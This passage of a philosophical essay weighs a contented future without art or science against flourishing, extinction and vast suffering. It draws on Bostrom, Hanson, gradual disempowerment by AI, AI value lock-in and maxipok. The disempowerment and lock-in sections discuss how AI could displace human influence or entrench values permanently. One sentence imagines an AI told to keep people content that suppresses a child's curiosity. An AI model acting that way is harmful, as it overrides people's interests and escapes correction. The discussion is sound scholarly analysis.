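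| How the goods combine | Fifth good at a tenth of its best | Fifth good gone |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 82% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 63% | 0% |
| Product | 10% | 0% |

Some moral views put an upper limit on value. If each unit of good closes half of the remaining gap to that limit, five units reach about 97% of it and four reach about 94%. Losing one of the five units then reduces the future's value by only about 3%.

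Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most plausible views with a limit are still demanding. If such a view counts goods and bads separately, a huge civilisation can fail to be mostly great because it uses as little as one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. The contented future contains no suffering, so it would do unusually well on such a view.

The additive result also depends on how we count the goods. If art, science and learning are three of the five goods instead of one, losing them leaves only 40% of the value, which is a catastrophe on Greaves's lower threshold even though the goods still add up. The goods may also differ in importance. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If art and discovery provide most of life's rare best moments,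 their share of the value could be much larger than a fifth. But intensity isn't the same as value, and love provides such moments too. The passage they quote from Bertrand Russell is about the ecstasy of love, which Ben's people can still feel.

### Evidence for adding or multiplying

One way to choose between the rules is to ask whether a good matters more when other things are going well. If goods add, a string quartet improves the world by the same amount whether its listeners are otherwise happy or wretched, whereas if they multiply, it does far more good when the listeners are happy. The prisoners who composed poems in solitary confinement are evidence against multiplication, because their poems seem to have been worth at least as much there as they would have been at home. This may be partly because the poems made them less miserable, so it would be better to compare people whose happiness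 the poems didn't affect.

We can also test the rules by varying the odds in Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble between the best future and extinction. If the contented future keeps 80% of the best future's value, we should give it up for the gamble only if the chance of success is above 80%. If it keeps none, we should take the gamble even if the chance is one in a million. Hardly anyone would, which is strong evidence that most people don't really believe in pure multiplication.

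Moorhouse and MacAskill would warn against relying too much on such reactions. They suspect that a future just within reach seems almost ideal until we get used to it and notice how much better things could be. That might explain why someone rates the contented future at 80% when it deserves 40%, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why people think that future is better than extinction.

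A stricter rule also implies that nothing else matters once one good is gone. With the score for art and science at zero, making Ben's people twice as happy or more just would add nothing. Most people who have ever lived knew no science, so if goods multiplied within each life, their lives would have been worthless however much they loved their families. If goods multiplied across a whole civilisation instead, everything before the first science would have been worthless, except perhaps as preparation for it.

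Multiplication is more plausible when one thing is no use without another. A population's total happiness is the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, so adding people doesn't increase the total if none of them is happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal. Their other evidence is that many moral views regard the present as a catastrophe because of one great flaw. Factory farming, for instance, may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. But addition can also explain this, since a large enough harm can outweigh a large good.

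The most plausible rule may lie in between, with happiness and love worth something alone and more alongside art and understanding. If *H* is the value of everything Ben's people still have, the future with art and science could be worth *H*(1 + *k*), where *k* measures how much they enrich the rest. Losing art and science would then destroy *k*/(1 + *k*) of the value. The loss passes Greaves's lower threshold only if *k* is greater than 1, which means that art and science more than double the value of everything else. To pass the higher threshold, they would have to make it more than ten times as valuable. Moore's organic wholes and Parfit's composite view both suggest that *k* is above zero, but neither provides an estimate of its size.

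Someone unsure which rule is right could average their results, weighted by her confidence in each. If the additive rule leaves 80% of the value and the multiplicative rule leaves none, the expected loss is more than half once her confidence in the multiplicative rule exceeds 37.5%, and more than nine-tenths once it exceeds 87.5%. This assumes the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on both rules. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a similar assumption arbitrary, and they show that other ways of comparing moral views can change which option is best.

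## Bostrom's worlds of pure work and of unconscious machines

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which competition gradually removes things that people value, although nobody wants this to happen. Neither future requires rulers like the Controllers in Huxley's World State, or a mind powerful enough to impose its preferences on everything else, as in Yudkowsky's dull future.

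Both futures involve uploads, computer programs that simulate a particular human brain based on a very detailed scan. An upload could do a person's job and copy itself almost instantly.

### Conscious workers and unconscious machines

In the world of pure work, which Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the inhabitants are conscious but do nothing except work. He suggests that much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying things for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, philosophy, literature, scientific discovery and friendship. People enjoy these things because doing so once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the most successful workers might be those who do only dull, repetitive labour, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

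In the world of unconscious machines, uploads hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs. An upload pays one program to do its accounts, then another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one that studies its goals and makes its personal decisions. More efficient rivals gradually replace the uploads who still do these things for themselves. Eventually, the economy may consist entirely of unconscious programs trading with one another.

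Bostrom calls this, in a sense, an uninhabited society, because its machines would produce enormous wealth but nobody would be there to benefit from it. He doesn't object to the machines being made of silicon, since he thinks a conscious upload would matter as much as a biological person. He compares them to corporations, which are complex and sometimes useful, but which most people value only for serving human beings.

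The workers lack art and friendship, but whether this makes their lives worse depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist might think the world of pure work excellent if the workers loved their jobs, while an objective-list theorist would think it very poor. Both would agree that the world of unconscious machines contains no welfare at all, because the machines have no lives that could go well or badly. The machines might still prove theorems, but if understanding requires consciousness, nobody would understand the proofs.

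The last conscious uploads could still be victims. An upload that replaces its only conscious part has died, even if its business continues under the same name. This death is bad for the upload in whatever way death is bad, but most of the loss consists of conscious lives that never begin.

The world of pure work is closer to the contented future, though it has also lost love, friendship and play. Bostrom never says its workers are content. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that competition might give digital workers more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming. Employers would have no reason to prefer joy unless it produced better work.

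### How competition could remove art

Human preferences already differ from those that would leave the most descendants. Bostrom points out that people who wanted to maximize their descendants today would probably do best by donating as much sperm or as many eggs as possible, which few people want to do. Many couples also have far fewer children than they could support. In the long run, people who want large families should become more common. Women in the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, have nine children on average.

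This process is slow in humans because children take years to grow up, but a population of uploads could double in days. No economy could keep growing that fast, so unless something limited copying, average income would fall until an upload could barely afford to keep running. Time spent on music would then leave it less time to earn the cost of another copy.

Suppose that 99% of uploads are music lovers at first and 1% do nothing but work. The total population stays the same, but each month the music lovers leave 95 copies for every 100 that an equal number of pure workers leave. After about 180 months, or fifteen years, 99% of the population are pure workers. This can happen even if no upload dislikes music or wants it to disappear. Each upload decides only how to spend its own time, and the music lovers can see what is happening but cannot stop it.

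Assadi thinks something similar happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this. But farmers' descendants invented writing and geometry, so a change that nobody chose can eventually produce art and learning as well as destroy them.

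Bostrom argues that although evolution has served us well so far, producing creatures who enjoy poetry, it may not continue to do so. Its past success could have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before producing anyone who could think about its history, thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success. And even if progress up to now was nearly inevitable, conditions may change.

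The argument is less convincing for science than for music. Competitors will keep paying for research that makes money, so science might last much longer and end only when no profitable discoveries remained. Bostrom also allows that mental functions may work best in groups about the size of a human mind, in which case uploads might not break themselves up into separate programs. He says we have no strong reason to expect either future or to rule either out.

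### Why display might not protect art

One reason to think art would survive is that it can be useful for showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a reliable sign of health. Writing poems and giving lavish parties may similarly advertise intelligence or wealth that is hard to observe directly. Advanced beings might still make art if they still had to prove their qualities.

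Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. First, many displays in nature help animals to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, there may be better ways of proving one's qualities. Banks already trust financial records more than an expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect an upload's mind directly. Third, an extravagant display need not be worth anything in itself, and Bostrom says future displays might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in north-western America, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

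Auditors could not replace every kind of display. The easiest way for an upload to prove its originality might be to compose something new. But competition would protect only the art that impressed employers or allies, and only until someone found an easier test.

### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings who remain conscious and keep interests other than work. They could lose the competition either by losing all their resources and dying out, or by surviving, perhaps with no fall in their numbers, while others came to own almost everything.

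Suppose that a billion music lovers keep their homes and concert halls while pure workers fill the rest of the galaxy. Bostrom calls this a disaster even if the music lovers lose nothing, because the workers are using resources that could have supported vastly more lives like those of the music lovers. Most of the future's potential value could therefore be lost even though the music lovers' culture survives. Like his view of permanent stagnation, this judgment assumes that it is a loss when good lives never begin.

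One remedy would be to stop pure workers from appearing. Careful checking could prevent errors when uploads copy themselves, but people also change as they learn, alter their abilities and form new kinds of society. To prevent all such changes, a society might have to ban experiments and reorganisation. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself, citing *Brave New World*. The remedy would also come too late, since he is sure that some people alive today would happily give up leisure if that let them make more copies of themselves.

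Bostrom prefers to change financial incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise minds that kept their own abilities and interests. He gives three reasons not to leave this to the market. The more productive side might rob the music lovers or lobby for unfair laws. The music lovers' own values might drift. And even if a million people want musicians to exist in the distant future, each may spend her money on something else because her own contribution would make almost no difference.

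A country that taxed outsourcing would fall behind one that didn't. Bostrom therefore argues that if competition would otherwise lead to one of his two futures, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. He thinks it could permit far more novelty than the fossilized world, because it could intervene later if something went wrong. He worries that under a singleton, an oppressive regime might become global and permanent.

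Mustapha Mond and his fellow Controllers also have no rivals, and they use their security to suppress art. A singleton could support music even if it was unproductive, but it could also abolish music without putting itself at a disadvantage. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on a similar danger, that a global totalitarian state could stagnate economically and scientifically without falling behind anyone.

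### Shulman's patient colonists

Carl Shulman thinks people with richer values could compete almost as well as anyone else, at least in space. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), he imagines two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as quickly, turning to creating good lives only once they have reached the most distant galaxies within range.

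This plan would barely slow the probes. A probe that can build copies of itself must carry an AI system and a vast amount of technical information. An instruction to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to this information, and slow the probe by perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Because space is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so chance events such as collisions with meteorites would matter more than such a small difference in speed, though in an endless universe the difference might eventually be decisive.

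On this plan, art could disappear for billions of years and then return at a set time. One commenter on the post, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, agrees that the plan could work but says it needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replies that it may be easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. A third worries that the colonists might have to use everything they had captured to defend it.

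Shulman's race ends when there are no more galaxies to claim, but competition between Bostrom's uploads may never end. An upload that has to pay for its own computing this month can't put off music until its rivals have gone. Shulman's argument therefore works best for a civilisation that has already stopped its members from competing in this way, as Bostrom wanted a singleton to do.

### Hanson's emulated workers

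Hanson gives a more favourable picture of uploads in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls them "ems", short for emulations, and expects most to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. They work most of the time for wages close to the cost of running them, but they live in comfortable virtual surroundings, free from hunger and disease, and still have friends, lovers and traditions.

Hanson's ems keep these things largely because he assumes engineers will learn to copy brains before they understand them well enough to take them apart. An em is then a whole human mind with minor adjustments, so an employer who wants its skill also gets its sense of humour, whereas Bostrom's outsourcers can separate the two. Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by ordinary clocks, though the ems would experience far more time. His picture is a good reason to think that pure competition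 needn't make life empty immediately, but weak evidence about a future lasting millions of years.

Assadi notes that futurist writers disagree about how good such lives would be. For anyone who values art and discovery for their own sake, the answer depends largely on how much of either the ems pursue outside work.

### Whether humanity will choose its future

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't bad by definition, but it may fall far short of the best possible one, since what helps someone compete is not always good. The AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe calls this danger "value erosion".

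Three things might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give people an advantage but that nobody wants. Countries could agree to restrain themselves, as many did when they limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their rivals. Some Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean, for example, remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

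If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three being missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no world government will arise, a 60% chance that countries will then fail to coordinate, and a 50% chance that defence will then have no great advantage. She should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 15% or more.

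Assadi concludes that nobody should dismiss the possibility without being very confident that at least one of the three will exist. But a person can be that confident without being very sure of any one of them. If she gives each an 80% chance even if the others fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. The true probability of an evolutionary future could be higher, because a world government might let competition continue, or might last a million years and then break up.

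Assadi also doubts that people can do much to stop competition, since it may shape history more than deliberate choices do. Attempts to create a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny.

### AI and the drift of culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about a world in which humans remain biological and AI systems gradually take over their roles. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, because companies, governments and audiences find AI more useful than people, and those who refuse to use it fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its future, which they would count as an existential catastrophe.

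They treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that spread from one person to another. A variant can spread by benefiting people or by exploiting their weaknesses, but until now it has needed human hosts. A custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create culture, choose what to pass on and eventually become much of its audience, this limited protection will weaken. Songs and ideologies could then spread because AI systems can process them easily, whatever their effect on people.

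Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online and journalists wrote about it, so it became part of the text that later AI systems learned from. Other companies' models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can spread through AI systems, but Sydney became famous because people found it interesting, so it is weak evidence that culture could do without people.

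Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, from an extreme one, absolute disempowerment. In the mild outcome, people might produce more and better art than ever while having less and less influence over culture as a whole. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing within societies that others dominate. They don't think relative disempowerment is obviously bad in itself. In the extreme outcome, culture might change too fast for people to understand or enjoy it, or might manipulate them into being passive consumers.

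People could lose their influence and still have wonderful music, and the adults of 2100 gave up art even though they had power. However, Kulveit and colleagues also describe how learning might decline. People who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to spend years acquiring it, even before the machines can perform it well. This seems a serious threat to professional training but less of one to learning for pleasure, since people still study chess although computers have played it better for decades.

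*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own property after their wages had disappeared. Because they would have most of the money, they would remain the main audience for culture, and AI systems would have to make culture that pleased them. People who fell for harmful culture would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The post argues that the most convincing versions of the danger involve either AI systems with the wrong goals or a few people holding all the power. Its author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI behaves well is about ten times less likely than either of these.

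This is a good reply if the danger is addiction or misery, which other people can see, but a much weaker one if the loss goes unnoticed. Contented people don't look badly off, so nobody would take them as a warning. Being able to pay for string quartets also makes no difference to people who don't want any. The post itself describes how this might happen, with people adopting beliefs that justify whatever is profitable and choosing AI advisers that play down what they are giving up.

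In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so a change in culture may feel like a change in their own taste. Sahoo infers that consumer boycotts and public consultations would come too late, because they depend on people who already object. Among other safeguards, Sahoo proposes an index of how much people still create, select and discuss culture themselves, with a compulsory review if any part of the index falls too quickly.

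Such an index could preserve evidence of a cultural loss that people no longer feel, as photographs of the baiji do for the Yangtze. But it would measure the share of culture that people make, not how good that culture is, and people might still make all of it even if only card games were left. Sahoo may also overstate how invisible cultural change is, since many artists already object strongly to AI-generated work.

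Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out organised resistance. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, but people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Expectations can also have large effects of their own, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Fear of advanced AI might therefore cause serious conflict before the AI exists, and a trend that seemed irreversible might reverse.

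Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect growing economic power to win political and cultural support for replacing people. Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, while many people still have something to defend. If resistance fails and a generation grows up without wanting what was lost, there may be nobody left to lead another attempt.

### Whether AI could make the loss permanent

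Competition alone may not keep art out of the world forever, because a new technology can change which practices are advantageous. Assadi points out that if technological change eventually stopped, the same practices might stay advantageous indefinitely. Ignorance may not keep art out forever either, since people can rediscover what they have forgotten. Advanced AI could make such a loss last much longer.

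Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss this possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Assadi cites their work to explain how a civilisation might preserve its values if it gave its most important decisions to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and because writing never records everything that someone meant. AI systems need not age, and they can store very detailed information about values. They can correct errors by comparing copies of that information, and go back to an earlier version if their goals drift.

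Suppose each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a particular instruction in any century, and the system restores whatever most of the copies contain. It fails only if at least two copies lose the instruction in the same century, which has a probability of about three in a million. With five copies, the probability of failure is about one in a hundred million.

A system this reliable could protect public funding for orchestras or enforce a ban on them. If it reduced the chance of anyone rediscovering music to one in a million each century, the chance of a rediscovery within a million years would be about 1%.

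These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. If every copy misunderstands an instruction in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. In a discussion of whether AI systems could trust one another, Assadi notes that systems like today's may find their own workings as hard to read or alter as we find our brains. They might then be unable to check whether their goals had changed.

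The system would also have to stay in control. Rivals or a civilisation from another planet could bring competition back. Hanson suggests that a world government without competitors might slowly decay, as old companies and legal systems seem to. These are reasons to doubt that any arrangement would last as long as the universe remains habitable, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that one could last for the next million years.

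AI could also keep art out of the world without anyone deciding against it. If people told a system to keep everyone content and never mentioned music or geometry, it might treat a child's curiosity as a problem to solve.

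## A contented future beside a future of suffering

An AI system that kept people content by suppressing their curiosity would also protect them from misery. To judge whether that is a good trade-off, we can compare four futures that each last a million years. In the flourishing future, people are happy and have art, science and learning. In the contented future, they are happy without these things. In the third, humanity dies out painlessly at the start and nobody replaces it. In the fourth, vast numbers of beings suffer terribly and cannot escape. We can assign these futures values of 100, 10, 0 and −100.

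The numbers are only illustrative, and a hedonist might give the contented future 100 as well. But they have a definite meaning if we measure futures by gambles on extinction, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do. A value of 10 then means the contented future is exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of flourishing and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. If we extend the method below zero, a value of −100 means an even chance of flourishing or vast suffering is exactly as good as extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they should give the fourth future a much lower number.

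### Suffering catastrophes and existential catastrophes

A suffering catastrophe is a future containing suffering on a vast scale, and the risk of one is called an s-risk. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering we should expect in the future. Tobias Baumann's definition, quoted in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), instead requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. If the future will contain an enormous amount of suffering anyway, an event could meet Baumann's definition and still be too small to meet Althaus and Gloor's.

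The fourth future is both a suffering catastrophe and an existential catastrophe, but each kind can occur without the other. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. The victims far outnumber everyone who has ever lived, but there is only one for every ten billion happy beings, so on many views the future keeps nearly all its value. The event is a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one. Painless extinction is an existential catastrophe without suffering, and so is the contented future if it is worth only 10.

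Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat s-risks as a special class of existential risks, which fits the fourth future but not Althaus and Gloor's example. They also describe "ikigai risks" (from the Japanese word for a purpose in life), in which people are safe and comfortable but feel adrift because AI does everything meaningful better than they can. Ben's people are better off in one respect, since they don't feel that their lives lack purpose.

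Contented people could still live in a world full of suffering if the victims were animals or machines. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that our abysmal treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any artificial minds that we come to regard as tools. People without science would struggle to find out whether the machines that served them could suffer. The comparison below assumes that the contented future contains no suffering, but a real future of this kind might contain catastrophic suffering that its people didn't notice.

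### Missing goods and present evils

On the scale above, the contented future is 90 units worse than the flourishing one, and vast suffering is 110 units worse than the contented future. These losses are similar in size but very different in kind.

The contented future lacks something good, whereas the future of suffering contains something terrible. Knutsson doubts that a missing good can be a disaster. A lifeless planet is not in a bad condition, and it would be no disaster if it stayed lifeless. This seems right about the planet, but nobody lives there who could have had anything better. A cheerful child whose parents never let her learn to read is also missing a good, and most people would think that something has gone wrong for her. The planet example is therefore more relevant to extinction than to the contented future.

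The victims of vast suffering also have a much clearer complaint than Ben does. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines adding to a happy world a group of innocent people whose lives are much worse than nothing, and who would all kill themselves if their torturers let them. Perhaps none of them would have existed in any other history, but each can still complain that it would have been better never to have lived. Ben can't say that about his own life. He can complain at most that nobody taught him geometry when someone could have.

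If visitors could change either world, Parfit's victims would beg for rescue, but Ben's people might turn down the chance to learn mathematics and go back to playing cards. Their refusal, like the satisfaction of Huxley's citizens, is weak evidence that they lack nothing. But the visitors would then have to persuade or overrule them, and overruling contented people needs a stronger justification than freeing people from torture.

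A reader of the forum post *Against Maxipok* argues that futures of vast suffering are unlikely. If a life is bad when the person living it would rather die, few lives should be bad as long as people can end their own. The reader makes an exception for anyone who creates suffering to threaten altruists. The argument seems too optimistic, because farm animals cannot choose to end their lives, and a conscious computer program could not do so if its owner kept restarting it.

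### How far moral theories agree

Moral theories disagree much more about the contented future than about the future of suffering. Three of the theories in the table below need some explanation.

On person-affecting views, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction. She thinks that causing extinction would be wrong because of what it would do to existing people, such as killing them early or causing them despair, and not because future people would never be born. Suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2022) recalls that he found the absence of sentient life tragic when he was a classical utilitarian, and points out that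 someone could instead consider it neutral, or even as good as things can be.

| Theory | Contented future compared with flourishing | Contented future compared with painless extinction | Vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | No loss if people are equally happy | Far better | Worst |
| Desire theories | Little loss, unless we count what people would have preferred | Better | Worst |
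| Objective-list views | Worse, by an amount that depends on how goods combine | Usually better | Worst |
| Perfectionism | Much worse | Perhaps only slightly better | Worst, unless it keeps the best things in life |
| Person-affecting views | Worse only for people alive when the loss happens | Better for people whom extinction would kill | Terrible for its victims, on most versions |
| Contractualism (Finneron-Burns) | Wrong to bring about only if someone has a strong enough objection | Wrongs fewer people, or wrongs them less | Gravely wrong to bring about |
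| Suffering-focused ethics (Vinding) | Little or no loss | Little or no difference | Worst by far |

The table simplifies a great deal. Contractualism is about which acts are wrong, so it doesn't rank the futures themselves. An objective-list theorist who multiplied the goods together could give the contented future a value of zero, the same as extinction.

The last column shows considerable agreement, but two extreme views treat the contented future and the future of suffering alike. One is a perfectionism that counts only the highest achievements in art and science. On this view, neither future has any value, because neither contains such achievements, and a future of torture that produced a few masterpieces could even be better than the contented one. Parfit's perfectionism doesn't have this result, because it gives the best things special weight without ignoring everything else.

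The other is a strict person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse for someone only if that person exists in both outcomes. Almost nobody born after 2300 exists in both, so neither future is worse for them. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) describe an asymmetric version of the view that avoids this conclusion. On this version, coming into existence can leave someone worse off than never existing, but can't leave anyone better off. Creating Parfit's victims is then bad for them, but it would have been bad for nobody if Ben had never existed.

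This difference in agreement gives someone unsure which theory is true a reason to worry more about suffering. She could think the contented future acceptable if she accepted ordinary hedonism, but she would have to be confident in an extreme view to think the same of the fourth future.

### The painless end of all life

Negative utilitarianism, the most extreme kind of suffering-focused ethics, holds that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters. Parfit noted in discussing world Z that this view implies it would be best to painlessly destroy all life on Earth, since only this would guarantee that nobody ever suffered again. He argues that anyone who firmly believes this outcome would be very bad should reject the theory.

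The contented future makes the problem clearer because it contains no suffering. A negative utilitarian must say it is exactly as good as an empty planet, even though it would include a million years of friendship, jokes and happy marriages.

Defenders of suffering-focused ethics can reply that they need not be negative utilitarians. Someone who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness can still prefer the contented future to extinction. She can also think that killing people against their will is wrong even if it is painless. Knutsson distinguishes voluntary extinction without any ill-being from involuntary extinction, and allows that each death in the involuntary kind could be a disaster for the person who dies. The wrongness of killing is a good reason not to destroy the world, but it doesn't fully answer Parfit, who objects to the outcome as well as the act. A negative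 utilitarian would still have to welcome a natural event that killed everyone instantly in their sleep.

Another reply is to accept the conclusion and explain away our horror. Nobody mourns the absence of life on Mars, so perhaps an empty Earth upsets us because we think of people dying. The EA Forum entry on dystopias similarly notes that Bostrom's world of unconscious machines might not be a catastrophe under suffering-focused ethics. But our preference for the contented future over an empty planet is hard to explain away. Even if everyone alive today died peacefully of old age in either case, many of us would still be glad that other people would go on to live happily.

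Defenders of negative utilitarianism can also argue that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. It would seem to recommend painlessly killing everyone if they could be replaced with slightly happier beings, which would also appall most people. This suggests that part of Parfit's objection applies to any theory that judges acts only by the total welfare they produce. But this reply doesn't support negative utilitarianism's distinctive claim that happiness counts for nothing.

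Althaus and Gloor recommend that people who want to reduce suffering cooperate with those who want humanity to have a long future, because values differ and both sides can gain from compromise. This advice is sensible and makes negative utilitarians much less dangerous in practice, but it doesn't make their theory more plausible.

### A gamble on flourishing

Suppose humanity can either choose the contented future for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of vast suffering. With the original values of 100 for flourishing, 10 for contentment and −100 for vast suffering, the gamble has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Contentment is worth only 10, so these values imply that we should gamble.

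Now let *w* be the weight we give to suffering compared with happiness. The gamble is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100*w* = 90 − 10*w*.

If *w* is 8, the two choices are equally good. If *w* is 10, the gamble is worth −10, which makes it worse than both contentment and extinction.

| Weight given to suffering | Value of the gamble | Largest risk of vast suffering worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45% |
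| 8 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | −10 | about 8% |
| 89 | −800 | 1% |

The last column gives the risk, 0.9/(1 + *w*), at which the gamble is only as good as contentment. Because this risk depends on *w*, people can still disagree about whether to gamble even if they agree about all the facts and agree that the contented future has lost nine-tenths of the best future's value.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reasons similarly about extinction. It compares reducing the risk of extinction to buying lottery tickets for every possible future, including the terrible ones. On this view, reducing the risk is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the amount of happiness needed to make up for each unit of suffering. The ratio in our gamble is nine to one, so anyone whose *w* is above 9 should prefer extinction.

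Some people would refuse the gamble however small the risk. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. The first premise is that enough lives of torture would be worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living, perhaps because of a constant mild headache. The second is that however many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough of these mildly bad lives as well makes the world worse overall. Replacing the mildly bad lives with enough lives of torture would make it worse still, so no number of happy lives could make up for the torture.

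The first premise is the weak point. A long series of pains, each slightly milder than the last, connects torture to headaches, and it is hard to see where in the series numbers stop mattering. This is Parfit's problem about Mozart and muzak in reverse. The premise is probably easier to believe than Parfit's claims about music, but it leads to trouble under any uncertainty. Over a million years, even the contented future would carry some small risk of terrible suffering. Someone who gave suffering infinite weight would then have to prefer painless extinction to that future.

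Knutsson objects to the gamble for a reason that doesn't depend on the value of *w*. The people who would flourish if the gamble succeeded are different from those who would suffer if it failed, and those who would suffer could never have consented to the risk. The gamble also wouldn't relieve anything bad, since the people in the contented future have nothing to be relieved of. Knutsson argues by analogy that it seems right to drive less carefully than usual, putting pedestrians at slightly greater risk, to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not merely to make someone's pleasure more intense.

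Knutsson thinks risking people's agony for impersonal value, such as scientific progress, is also troubling, and compares it to accepting the deaths of innocent people for national glory. This is a serious challenge to anyone who would take that risk for art and science. But the principle may forbid too much. Parents who have a child expose someone to a small risk of terrible suffering without consent, and they are usually not trying to relieve anything bad in the child's life. If having children is permissible, some risks of this kind must be acceptable, and the size of the risk matters.

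### Testing Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom proposes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok.

If the contented future is worth only 10, it counts as an existential catastrophe, so choosing it gives no chance of an OK outcome. The gamble gives a 90% chance and is therefore the better choice under maxipok. Unfortunately, it would still be the better choice if the chance of flourishing were only 1% and the chance of vast suffering were 99%. That gamble has an expected value of −98, even with no extra weight on suffering.

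Maxipok makes this mistake because it treats all failures alike. Suppose we could replace a 10% chance of vast suffering with a 10% chance of the contented future. This would increase expected value by 11 units, but the probability of an OK outcome would stay the same, so the rule gives no reason to do it.

The rule also depends too much on where we draw the line. Suppose the flourishing future is worth 100, and a future is OK if it is worth at least 50. If the contented future is worth 49, then under maxipok we should give it up for a 1% chance of flourishing and a 99% chance of extinction. If it is worth 51, we should keep it even if the alternative is a 99% chance of flourishing and a 1% chance of extinction. Both recommendations are bad, and a difference of two units in the contented future's value is enough to change one into the other.

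Bostrom calls the rule at best a rule of thumb, useful because altruistic effort is scarce and existential catastrophes involve enormous losses. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst outcome. Under maximin, we should choose contentment over our gamble, because the worst outcome is 10 with contentment and −100 with the gamble. Bostrom rejects maximin because some risk of extinction always remains. Extinction is then the worst case whatever we do, so maximin implies that we should all just enjoy ourselves now.

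In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with very high value and one with little or none, and nothing we do can produce a future in between. If that is right, our actions matter much only when they shift probability from the low-value cluster to the high-value one.

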